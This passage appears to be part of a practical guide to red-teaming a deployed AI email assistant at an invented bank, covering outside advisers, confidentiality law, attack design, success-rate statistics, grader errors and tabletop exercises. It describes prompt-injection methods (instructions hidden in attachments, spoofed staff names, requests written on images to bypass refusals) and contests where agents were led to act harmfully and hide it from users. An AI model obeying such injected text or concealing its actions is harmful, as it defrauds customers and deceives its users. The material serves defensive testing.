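OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Europol published these findings, and said the new model was less likely to answer forbidden requests. Europol tried its list of criminal uses again on GPT-4, and every one still worked. In some cases the harmful answers were more advanced than the earlier model's. An operator can run the same kind of check with little effort by keeping every attack that worked and repeating it whenever the supplier changes the model.

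The workshops were less useful for estimating damage. Europol noted that all the information ChatGPT gave was already on the internet, and argued that the chatbot made it much easier to understand and use. That is plausible, but trying out prompts cannot show how much extra crime would follow. All the participants came from inside Europol, which called their list far from exhaustive. Europol also kept a longer version for police only, so a company that talks to an officer may learn things missing from the public one.

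The FBI's Countershift campaign began on 30 November 2026 and runs until 1 March 2027. Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, reported that all 55 of the bureau's field offices would take part (the FBI counts 56 in its own strategy). Banks, small businesses, utilities and police departments can join. Caputo notes that most businesses deal with their local FBI office only after an attack, and that the campaign is meant to put them in touch with the bureau's cyber teams faster.

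The campaign followed an FBI warning about ARTEX, an AI tool that several groups had used to break into organisations since at least August. Leatherman said that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, pointed out that the announcement left out how common this was. He also reported that Microsoft had seen a group based in Cambodia use ARTEX against financial institutions, mainly in Southeast Asia.

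Most of Countershift concerns attackers who use AI, but one of its six areas covers an organisation's own AI. The FBI advises organisations to limit what their AI tools can do and to require human approval for important decisions, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. The example bank's $500 limit follows the first recommendation. Whether the bank follows the second depends on what counts as important, since fifty $480 refunds in a weekend would be important even though a single one probably isn't.

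The FBI campaign also warns about impostors who get into real accounts through the account-recovery process. The bank's assistant has a similar weakness because it can send a refund to a new account. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* that the bureau also wants organisations to decide in advance who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. For the bank, this means deciding who can switch off the assistant on a Saturday night.

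Europol and the FBI started these projects themselves. No operator asked police in either project what damage an attack on its own AI could do, so neither shows how well such a consultation works. A bank could use Countershift to contact its local office, then ask about its own system.

### Academics

Academic researchers know how attacks on AI work and how to measure them. They can tell the bank which weaknesses recur across models and which defences failed as soon as attackers knew about them. They are also used to asking how many attacks must fail before anyone can call a system resistant, which managers may never have considered.

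Academics often know less about what a criminal would bother to do. Many published attacks require a copy of the model, which a thief emailing the bank would not have. Universities also reward researchers for new and clever attacks, but Microsoft's testers found that simple tricks often work just as well. The bank should therefore ask for the simplest attack that might succeed, which may not be the one the researcher most wants to try.

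Academics in different fields know very different things. A computer scientist can explain how hidden text gets past a filter, but a criminologist is more likely to know why fraudsters pick one bank over another, and an economist may have studied what fraud costs its victims. Comiter mentions academics in connection with damage, so an operator that invites only computer scientists could miss much of the expertise he had in mind.

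Most academics want to publish their results, which helps other operators learn but worries a bank whose weakness might appear in a journal. The two sides can agree that the bank will see a draft, remove customers' details and have a fixed time to make repairs. The agreement should set a publication date, because many weaknesses in language models have no known fix and a paper that has to wait for one may never appear. The bank should not ask for a veto over unwelcome findings, because good researchers would probably refuse those terms.

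Universities usually also require an ethics review before their staff do research on people, particularly if it involves deception. If a professor wants to publish how the bank's unsuspecting clerk behaved, the review might take longer than the eight-week project. It would be simpler to have the professor advise on attacks against the copy and leave the clerk out of the research.

Good questions for an academic include:

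- What would an attacker need to have or know before this attack could work?
- Has anyone made it work on a complete product, or only on a model in a laboratory?
- Which of our defences would fail against someone who knew about them?
- Would you expect the result to hold after the supplier's next update?
- What result would convince you that we are wrong about this risk?

### Think tanks

Think tanks study effects that reach beyond one organisation. Suppose thirty banks use the same supplier's model to answer emails. An email that tricks the model into issuing a false refund at one bank might work at many of the others, and thieves could try them all within a day. Each bank would see only its own modest loss. An analyst who studies the whole sector is more likely to ask how large the combined loss would be, whether customers would stop trusting emails from any bank, and who would warn the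 other banks after the first attack.

Some think tanks also know how to design exercises. On 27 April 2026, the US Army held a half-day tabletop exercise at the Pentagon for 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, helped design and moderate it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In the scenario, an enemy used AI during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The players had to identify existing AI tools that could help the defenders.

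This exercise concerned AI as a defence, and the Army's account describes no attack on the Army's own AI. It does show that a think tank can help bring senior people from competing companies together to work on a shared problem. The general who leads Army Cyber Command said he came away with 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product. The absence of products is reassuring, because the Army had asked technology executives what technology it should use. But the only evidence of success comes from the Army's own press office, and the list does not show that anything improved.

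Government agencies, as well as think tanks, can design exercises, as CISA did for AI incidents in 2024. An operator too small to interest a think tank could ask its industry's information-sharing centre how an attack would affect the sector.

Think tank analysts are unlikely to know how the bank's refund tool works, and may have no engineer among them. Those who work mainly on national crises may also give too much weight to the most dramatic outcome. If an analyst says that an attack on the assistant could start a run on the bank, managers should ask how each step would lead from a $480 refund to a run. If one of those steps is very unlikely, the warning may still be worth recording, but it should not determine the bank's plan.

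In return for advice, think tanks may want a fee, material they can publish, or access to companies and officials. Many also depend on donors with an interest in the subject. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021, and Google was among the companies at the Army's exercise. A client would want to know about this connection, though it does not show that anyone slanted the exercise.

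The bank can ask a think tank who funds it and whether the AI supplier is a donor. It can also show the scenario to a second analyst with different backers. Funding matters less for a scenario, which the bank can check step by step, than for a recommendation to keep or drop the assistant. It is worth asking academics the same questions, since AI companies fund some university research.

Questions for a think tank might be:

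- Who else would an attack on us affect, and how soon?
- What would change if the same attack hit every customer of our supplier at once?
- Which public bodies would become involved, and what would they want from us?
- Which steps in this scenario have happened before?

### The people an attack would affect

Police, academics and think tanks can all overlook people who are harmed without being victims of a crime. Suppose the example bank discovers a theft and freezes every refund for a week. A customer who needed a $300 refund to pay the rent may have nothing to report to the police, and will probably not appear in a study of AI security. A think-tank analyst concerned with the banking system may not notice the customer either.

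One remedy is a public red-team exercise, in which outsiders with no professional role in testing attack a system. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run in 2024.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with NIST, September to October | 457 people enrolled online; any adult living in the US could join | Three language models that advised on meals, travel or films |
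| CAMLIS, a cybersecurity conference, 24 to 26 October | Two teams chosen from the pilot's 30 highest scorers | AI models and office software submitted by four owners |
| Singapore government challenge, late in the year | People from nine countries, online and in person | Language models, for bias in different languages and cultures |

The case for opening a test to the public rests on the weaknesses of in-house teams. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the members of such teams are often too alike, and that they look for harms on the developer's list and miss those that users would name. General lists of harms may also fit badly with local customs. The researchers add that public testing could give small companies access to testing they could not afford alone.

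These arguments are reasonable, but there is little evidence for them. Several of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, and their short paper does not compare the public's findings with those of an in-house team testing the same systems. Volunteers are also not representative of the public. Someone who spends an evening trying to make a chatbot reveal the end of a film may have little in common with a customer who relies on a refund. The CAMLIS exercise was even less representative because it selected the best attackers.

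Public exercises also tend to come late. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that organisers invited the public only to evaluate systems already built, and gave them no direct influence over systems still in development. The researchers think such events help people learn about AI and its failures, but want discussion of safety to start from the harm people experience in everyday life.

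A large public event would be a poor choice for the example bank because it would teach strangers how to steal refunds. Any wording that worked on the copy might also work on the live assistant the same night. The bank could instead invite twenty or thirty customers to use the copy and describe what would happen to them if the assistant failed. It could also consult a charity that advises people in debt, or the staff who handle its own complaints. They may know which delays customers can tolerate and which can lead to someone losing their home.

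### Confidentiality

Advisers can do their job only if the bank gives them information a thief could use. They may also tell the bank things that would help a criminal avoid arrest. Both sides therefore need to agree who else may see what they share.

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams often use. The person who provides the information chooses the label.

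| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who rely on that organisation for cybersecurity and need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels can restrict what an operator tells its supplier. If a detective gives the bank an Amber warning about a new email trick, the bank must ask the detective before passing it to the company that makes the model, because that company is not the bank's client. Asking is easier during the meeting than a week later, when thieves are already using the trick.

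The protocol is a convention and has no legal force by itself. The bank can put a duty of confidence into its contracts with an academic or a think tank, but police officers cannot promise to keep everything secret. An officer who hears about a real theft may have to record it or open an investigation. If a case reaches court, prosecutors may have to give the defence any material that helps the accused. Public-records laws may also cover police notes, though they often exempt active investigations. These duties differ between countries, so the bank's lawyer should ask the force about them before the first meeting. In an early conversation, the bank can usually describe an invented theft and leave out real names.

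Many companies also worry that police will pass what they learn to a regulator. Leatherman calls this a misconception and says that the FBI does not share information with regulators for regulatory purposes, though his assurance covers only the FBI.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Some companies have a lawyer commission a security report in the hope that privilege will keep it from opponents in a lawsuit, but this does not always work. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission it. A company may also lose privilege by showing a protected document to outsiders, including the police. The example bank could keep its lawyer's advice in a separate document and give outside advisers only the facts they need.

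### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the risk of sharing. It allows companies to voluntarily share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. An indicator is, roughly, information that describes a threat, such as a malicious website or a new method of attack. Lawyers often call the Act CISA 2015, but a different law created the agency CISA.

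Companies that share this information as the Act requires are protected from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits over the sharing, and public-records laws do not apply to what they share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). They do not lose privilege or trade-secret protection by sharing, the law firm Perkins Coie explains, and the Act limits how federal agencies may use the information. In exchange, companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

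The law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the protection covers only information that qualifies under the Act. In a long conversation with an adviser, the example bank could share the text of an email that a thief used against its assistant, an estimate of its losses, and the story of how a clerk overlooked nine false refunds. The text of the email probably qualifies, but the other two probably do not.

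The bank is generally protected from lawsuits over sharing information with the federal government only if it uses a channel that the Department of Homeland Security runs, so an informal talk with an FBI agent may not qualify. The Act also has no provisions specific to AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. A prompt injection seems to be a method of attack in the ordinary sense, but Congress did not have language models in mind in 2015. The bank's lawyer should check that the protection applies before anyone relies on it.

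Congress has also let the Act lapse twice, first at the end of September 2025. It restored the Act in November, let it lapse again briefly early in 2026 and then extended it to 30 September, Federal News Network reports. A further extension carried it to 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, but by early November the Senate had not begun to debate its own version, according to MeriTalk. Federal News Network names Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech, as the main obstacle to a long renewal. Anyone who plans to share information under the Act after 11 December 2026 needs to check that it is in force on the day they share it, and whether its terms have changed.

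### Tests that involve illegal material

Some tests require legal permission that no adviser can give, including police officers and university ethics committees. For example, the operator of an image generator may want to know whether users could make it produce sexual images of children. Ofcom has warned that a tester in Britain who succeeds in doing this commits a crime.

In November 2025, the British government proposed a way to make such tests legal. AI developers and child-protection organisations would need authorisation from ministers before checking whether models can produce this material. An operator that only bought its model should not assume it would qualify, and should take legal advice on the rules in force at the time.

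Testers without authorisation can lawfully check whether the model makes sexual images of adults and whether it makes ordinary pictures of children, without ever combining the two. If it does both, the operator has reason to worry and can ask the supplier or an authorised organisation to investigate. Testers should also agree beforehand on whom to call if the model unexpectedly produces an illegal image, because saving or emailing it as evidence may be another offence.

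The example bank's assistant produces only text, so testing it raises a more ordinary problem. To imitate the fraud gang, testers could probably buy a stolen list of customers' names, but they would be paying criminals for real people's data and might be breaking the law. The bank gives them a list of invented customers instead.

### The example bank's advisers

The bank chooses four advisers: a detective from the regional fraud squad, a computer scientist who studies prompt injection, a think-tank analyst who works on financial security, and a debt adviser from a charity. It sets aside six of its 20 planning days to prepare for conversations with them and act on what they say. The bank, the advisers and their answers are invented.

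The head of fraud drafts the questions and strikes out any whose answer would not change the bank's plans.

| Adviser | Question | What the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Detective | How soon do gangs move stolen money? | How often the clerk reads the refund log |
| Detective | Would a gang spend $5,000 on this? | The attackers in the scope statement |
| Computer scientist | Where could an attacker hide instructions, apart from the email's text? | How the testers divide their 25 days |
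| Analyst | Who else uses this supplier's model? | Whom the bank would warn, and how |
| Debt adviser | What happens to a customer whose refund is a week late? | Which harms the bank counts |

The detective says that gangs usually empty the first account within two hours and like to start on a Friday evening. No clerk reads the refund log at weekends, although the managers had thought of the clerk as a daily check. A theft that starts after Friday's check could run for almost three days, until Monday afternoon, and by then the bank would have little chance of getting the money back. The managers move half of the live attempts to a weekend and make sure a member of the control group will be awake to stop them.

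The computer scientist points out that the assistant also reads attachments and the name that a sender types into an email program. The testers had not planned to try either. She wants to publish the results, and the bank agrees to let her do so 90 days after the final report, provided she does not name the bank. The debt adviser says that some customers borrow at very high rates to cover a missing refund, so the bank adds the cost of delays to its list of harms.

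The advisers disagree about the gang's budget. The detective doubts that a gang would spend $5,000 before seeing any money, and expects one member to send a few emails at no cost and move on if they fail. The computer scientist replies that somebody else may do the expensive work and post a successful wording online, where the gang can copy it for free. Both could be right, so the bank asks its testers to begin with the cheapest attacks and record how much time and money each success takes. It can then see how far a gang would get before it had to spend anything.

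## Attacking the system and reading the results

Ofcom describes a red-team exercise in four steps. The operator assembles a team and sets objectives, the team attacks the system, the team analyses the results, and the operator acts on them. The example bank has already set its objectives in its scope statement and has some advice about its likely attackers, so it only has to assemble a team before the attacks begin.

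### The team

Ofcom suggests mixing generalists, such as software testers and hackers, with specialists in the harm and engineers who can automate some of the work. Some companies also invite outsiders. Snap, which runs Snapchat, offered hackers a reward for every weakness they found in some of its AI features and gave them about a hundred descriptions of images to aim for. One of Snap's safety staff was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

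However, an operator that pays only for successful attacks may never hear about the failed ones, which it needs to calculate a success rate. The example bank therefore pays two outside testers by the day. They work with an investigator from the bank's fraud team and the engineer who connected the assistant to the refund tool. The engineer knows the system best but might skip an attack that the design is supposed to prevent, so the hired testers choose what to try.

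### Writing and running the attacks

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the team describes every attack under the same five headings. The right-hand column applies them to an invented attack on the example bank.

| Heading | What it covers | At the example bank (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete product or model under test | The assistant, its email software, the customer look-up and the refund tool |
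| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A member of a fraud gang |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method at each stage and the steps needed to repeat it | Prompt injection through an attachment |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The assistant treats text in an attachment as an instruction |
| Impact | The harm that follows | A $480 refund goes to the gang |

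In one of Microsoft's operations, the actor was a person in distress, and the testers played that role to see how a chatbot would answer. When possible, the testers name tactics and techniques using two public catalogues maintained by MITRE, so that readers can tell whether two reports describe the same method.

Two of Microsoft's cases show why testers should try every way into a system. In the first, testers attacked a model that accepts text and images. It usually refused when they typed a request for help with something illegal, but often complied when they wrote the request on an image. Testers who had only typed their requests would have thought the refusals worked well.

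The second case involved an AI service that processes videos. The testers found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and that an attacker could upload a malicious file to reach the service's internal resources. The service's owners updated the program and isolated it from the network. The flaw was in ordinary software, so prompting the model would not have revealed it. The program that opens attachments for the example bank's assistant could have the same kind of flaw.

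Writing attacks by hand is slow. According to Ofcom, Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attack prompts from 324 paid workers. Software can produce variations much faster. Microsoft's free toolkit, PyRIT, can rewrite a prompt in many ways, disguise it, continue an attack over several exchanges and score the replies. It can also repeat an attack many times, which helps testers estimate how often that attack works.

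Bullwinkel and colleagues still leave much of the work to people, who decide which risks matter, design attacks that combine several parts of a system and recognise harms that nobody has defined yet. The team finds AI scoring good enough to detect hate speech, but less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has called in experts to judge the material.

The example bank divides the work in a similar way. Its testers first spend several days exploring, changing each email based on the last reply. They don't count these attempts, because testers will succeed more often when they pursue a promising idea than when they work through a list. They then choose 40 attack emails that cover every method in their plan, including methods that failed during exploration. Software sends each email to the isolated copy ten times, for a total of 400 attempts, and restores the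 copy to its original state after each one.

### Recording a finding

Because a language model's replies vary, a note that "an attachment fooled the assistant" will be of little use to the engineer who has to fix the problem. For each attempt, the bank's testers save:

- the exact email, attachments and follow-up messages;
- the model version, the assistant's written instructions and the settings of any filters;
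- the assistant's replies and everything it asked the refund tool to do;
- the result, and who or what graded it.

They also record how many of the ten tries worked for each email and how many hours and dollars the email took to write, to help settle the advisers' disagreement about a gang's budget.

Counting attempts is especially important when testing AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a traditional security flaw can usually be reproduced and explained. But when a prompt draws a harmful reply from a model, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would work too.

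These records would be valuable to a thief, so the bank restricts access to them. The testers pass on urgent findings before the report is finished. When they discover that an instruction hidden in an attachment produces refunds, they call the control group, which lowers the live assistant's refund limit to $50 while testing continues on the copy.

### Large tests of AI agents

The closest published parallel to the bank's exercise is a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 attempts. Participants sent emails designed to make the assistant send a message its user had not asked for. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant read the email, the defences failed to detect it and the assistant used its email tool with the right details.

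Most attacks failed at one of these stages. Participants wrote about 208,000 different emails. Roughly 29,000 of them triggered the tool, and only about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. A bank that tested its assistant with the filters switched off could therefore greatly overestimate the danger. If it recorded only the final outcome, it would not know which defence had stopped an attack.

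A contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with help from AI companies and government institutes, tested a larger range of agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 invented scenarios and 13 models. In each scenario, an agent doing a harmless job, such as checking someone's email, came across text written by a participant. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to its user. For example, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

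After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as email or shopping software were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for agents that wrote code.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. A thief might not have that information. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their extra filters. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because the average includes many attempts by beginners. A skilled thief could do better than the average participant, particularly against a system that allows follow-up messages.

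The percentages also depend on what the organisers count as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. Dividing the successes by submissions instead of attempts gives 12.8%. For Gray Swan's earlier contest, in March and April 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and more than 62,000 successes, or about 3.4%. The paper gives an average success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts.

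### The example bank's success rate

Twelve of the bank's 400 attempts end with a refund in a test account, an attack success rate of 3%. This figure applies to these 40 emails, sent to this copy with its usual filters on and followed by up to ten more messages each.

Another 400 attempts would probably not produce exactly twelve successes. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson method is suitable when successes are rare. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

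(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the bank, this gives about 1.7% to 5.2%.

A thief can try more than once, which makes a 3% success rate more serious than it may sound. If the result of one attempt does not affect the chances of another, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.97^50, or about 22%. The thief would therefore have about a 78% chance of getting at least one refund. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 3% gives 58% and 93%.

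Even if none of the 400 attempts had worked, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of attempts to estimate the highest rate reasonably consistent with no successes. At 0.75%, a thief with 50 independent tries would have a 31% chance of getting at least one refund.

### Why attempts are rarely independent

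The bank's twelve successes came from only three of its 40 emails.

| Attack email (invented) | Refunds in ten tries |
|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in an attachment | 7 |
| Sender's name imitates the bank's staff | 4 |
| False claim that the bank promised a refund | 1 |
| Each of the other 37 | 0 |

Against the same assistant, with the same 3% success rate, a thief's chances depend on how the thief chooses emails. A thief who picks one of the 40 at random for every attempt has the 78% chance calculated above. Assuming that only three of the 40 can ever work, a thief who picks one at random and sends it 50 times has a chance of about 7.5%. But a thief who has learned online that the attachment works could expect about 35 refunds from 50 emails, unless somebody noticed.

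The interval of 1.7% to 5.2% is also too narrow, because it treats ten copies of one email as ten different emails. If the bank wants to know what share of attack emails would work at least once in ten tries, it has three successes in 40, not twelve in 400, which gives a Wilson interval of roughly 3% to 20%. To narrow it, the testers would have to write more emails, since sending the same ones again would not help much.

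Real tests provide some evidence of the same pattern. When US government evaluators repeated their attacks on an AI agent, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Testing each attack only once had understated the risk. If every try had had an independent 57% chance of success, two tries would have brought the rate to 82%, and further tries would have taken it close to 100%. The actual rise was smaller, so some attacks probably worked almost every time and others hardly ever.

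Attackers also learn from each other and from their own failures. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against several models rose more steeply at certain points, possibly when participants discovered an effective approach and reused it. One participant, or very few, produced a family of near-identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A bank's defences may also change between attempts. A clerk who spots the first false refund will look harder at the second, so later attempts are less likely to succeed.

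The bank's testers use their 20 live attempts to check whether the assistant behaves as the copy did. They use the attachment email every time, sending half of the emails at a weekend, and ask for $48 because of the lower limit. The live assistant pays eight times. The testers can't add these payments to the twelve successes in 400 attempts, because they chose the email that had worked best. The clerk does not query any of the payments, but refunds under $50 are easy to overlook.

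### Grading errors

The bank can trust its count of twelve because the refund tool records every payment. Abdelnabi and colleagues similarly checked whether the assistant had used its tool, which a program can do without interpreting anything. Checking whether an attack has achieved other goals requires judgement. For example, a person or a program has to read the replies to find out whether the assistant has revealed a customer's details.

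The simplest automatic graders look for particular words, and they make many mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful attacks on a model. The researchers read the replies and found that most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. They estimate that such graders detect about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of failures as successes.

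False alarms are a serious problem when real successes are rare. If *r* is the true success rate, *s* the share of successes that the grader detects and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged attempts that really succeeded is:

*rs* ÷ (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If the bank had used such a grader on its 400 attempts, it would have caught about eleven of the twelve successes but also marked about 116 of the 388 failures as successes. The bank would have reported a success rate of about 32% instead of 3%, and only about one in twelve of the reported successes would have been real.

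AI models make better graders than word searches, but their results can still differ widely. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic graders to the same replies from two language models. For one model's 520 replies, one grader gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human reader found 5.0%. The first grader missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, and the second counted refusals that mentioned bombs as successful attacks. The two graders also gave different results for which model was easier to attack, though the human reader found little difference.

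Even with a single grader, the success rate can vary widely depending on the threshold testers set. One AI grader in the study scored replies from 1 to 5. When the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as successes, the rate was 4.6%, but when they counted only 5s, it was 1.3%. One of the researchers made all of the human judgements, so they are a useful reference point but not definitive.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, that AI graders do only slightly better than chance when judging attacks. That probably exaggerates the problem for most operators, because people labelled only replies that another AI grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out easy cases where a model plainly refused. Its warning about repeated attempts is more widely useful. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attack that produces 100 harmless replies has a 63%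 chance of at least one false success. Testers who try thousands of variations and keep the highest-scoring reply may mostly be finding the grader's mistakes.

Using several graders can reduce grading errors. *AdversaBench* (2026) notes that a lenient grader misses real failures and a strict one exaggerates them, and that testers with a single grader can't tell when either is happening. It uses three AI graders, and a fourth settles disagreements. This helps if the graders make different mistakes, but not if they all mistake a polite refusal for a successful attack.

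People also make mistakes. An interviewee told Ofcom that testers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing material. Testers may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Wan and colleagues observe that someone who can program can judge whether code would work, but may believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. At the example bank, the fraud investigator would know something a tester might not, that the last four digits of an account number are enough to help a fraudster.

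### Checking a sample

Operators can measure a grader's mistakes by having people grade some of the same attempts. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, people graded 100 attempts drawn at random from across the test conditions, without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. They agreed with the AI on 96, and the other four were all false alarms by the AI.

Agreement of 96% may be excellent for an attack that often works, but it can be misleading when successes are rare. A grader that wrongly flagged 4% of failures would add about 16 false successes to the example bank's 12 real ones. The bank should therefore count misses and false alarms separately instead of relying on a single agreement figure.

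Suppose an AI grader reads the bank's 400 conversations and flags 20 for revealing customers' details. People can easily read all 20 and discard the false alarms, but finding the leaks the grader missed is harder. If the testers read 100 of the remaining 380 at random and find no leaks, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of the unflagged conversations, or about eleven, could still contain one.

With only 400 conversations, it would be safer to read them all. At five minutes each, this would take about 33 hours, so two people should share the work, given how tired reviewers become after 20. Both should first grade the same 50 conversations independently. If they often disagree, the definition of a leak is probably unclear, and they should rewrite it before going on. An operator with 40,000 conversations must rely on samples, and should report how many it checked and what mistakes it found.

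### Repairing and testing again

Ofcom's last step is to act on the results. Experts told Ofcom that firms find this difficult and sometimes skip it because they are eager to release a product. A developer can retrain its model, while an operator that bought one can at least filter its inputs or outputs.

Operators need to test whether a repair has worked. Ofcom cites a 2023 test of OpenAI and Google chatbots by the news-rating company NewsGuard. Five months after the companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards, the chatbots produced as many false stories as before.

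Repeating old attacks is necessary but not enough. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when testers wrote new attacks for the upgraded model. The email contest handled this well in its second phase. Abdelnabi and colleagues improved the defences and blocked attacks from the first phase, along with paraphrases of them, so participants, who knew how the defences worked, had to find new attacks.

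The example bank tries a filter on the copy. The filter looks for instructions in attachments and for senders posing as staff. The testers send the three successful emails ten more times each, and none of the 30 attempts works. By the rule of three, the true success rate for those emails could still be as high as 10%. The testers then write ten new emails designed to get past the filter and send each one ten times. One of them produces two refunds, so the success rate is 2% of 100 attempts, with an interval of about 0.6% to 7%. That interval overlaps the range from before the repair, and the new emails are different from the old ones, so the bank can't yet claim that the filter has made the assistant safer overall.

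The filter also has to let honest customers' emails through. In the email contest, the organisers adjusted their detection software so that it flagged fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. At the example bank, flagging 5% of honest refund requests would delay about 20 of them a week. The testers therefore also run several hundred ordinary emails through the filter.

Microsoft repeats this cycle of attack and repair several times, partly because a repair can introduce new weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make an attack cost more than it would earn, and do not expect to make any system impossible to break. The bank's records show that a tester needed four hours to write the original attachment email and 19 hours to write the one that beat the filter. By this rough measure, the filter has made the attack nearly five times as much work, but at $480 a refund, a thief who could keep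 using the new email would soon recover the cost of those 19 hours.

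## Rehearsing a successful attack with outsiders in the room

After the example bank's tests and one repair, one email can still get past its filter, but the testers can't say how much money the bank would lose if a gang got hold of it. The loss depends largely on people who took no part in the test attacks, such as the helpline worker who answers a puzzled customer or the manager who can switch off the assistant, so the same email might cost one bank a thousand dollars and another thirty thousand.

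The bank could learn some of this by attacking the live system for longer, but its rules stop the testers at $10,000, and no bank would let them steal from real customers to see how the customers reacted. In a tabletop exercise, the bank can talk through how the attack would continue past that point.

### How the exercise works

The organisers start from an attack that worked and list, in order, what might happen next. The facilitator announces these events, called injects, one by one, and the players respond using only what they would know by then. The organisers mainly need to ask who would notice, who would decide what to do, who they would tell, and what would be lost in the meantime.

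A story that starts from a real finding is harder to dismiss. If the organisers had made up the attack, the head of operations could object that the assistant would never make such a payment. The events after the attack are still invented, and outsiders can point out which are implausible.

Announcing the events in order also reduces hindsight bias. If players hear at the outset that a gang will steal for three days, they will all promise to switch off the assistant after the first complaint, even though on a real Saturday that complaint would be one odd phone call among dozens.

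The players need to include people from outside the security team. *Gather around the table* (Garriott, 2024), an article for American bankers, lists participation from outside the IT department among the benefits of these exercises. For the example bank, the most important player might be the helpline supervisor, who had no role in the red-team exercise.

An operator doesn't have to design the whole exercise itself. CISA (2024) offers financial firms a ready-made tabletop exercise manual, with blanks for the organisation's name and the date. The example bank would still have to write its own attack scenario.

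### CISA's exercise of June 2024

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. CISA says more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, as did the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Justice. Brett Leatherman, then a deputy in the FBI's cyber division, gave the closing remarks. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

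CISA kept the details private at first but has since released the scenario, which accompanies its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The scenario has three modules and runs from Day 1 to Day 64. It begins with a poisoned email filter, which can let through messages it should block while appearing to work normally. It later includes a malicious model download. Companies often download ready-made AI models, and some kinds of model file can carry hidden code that runs when someone opens them.

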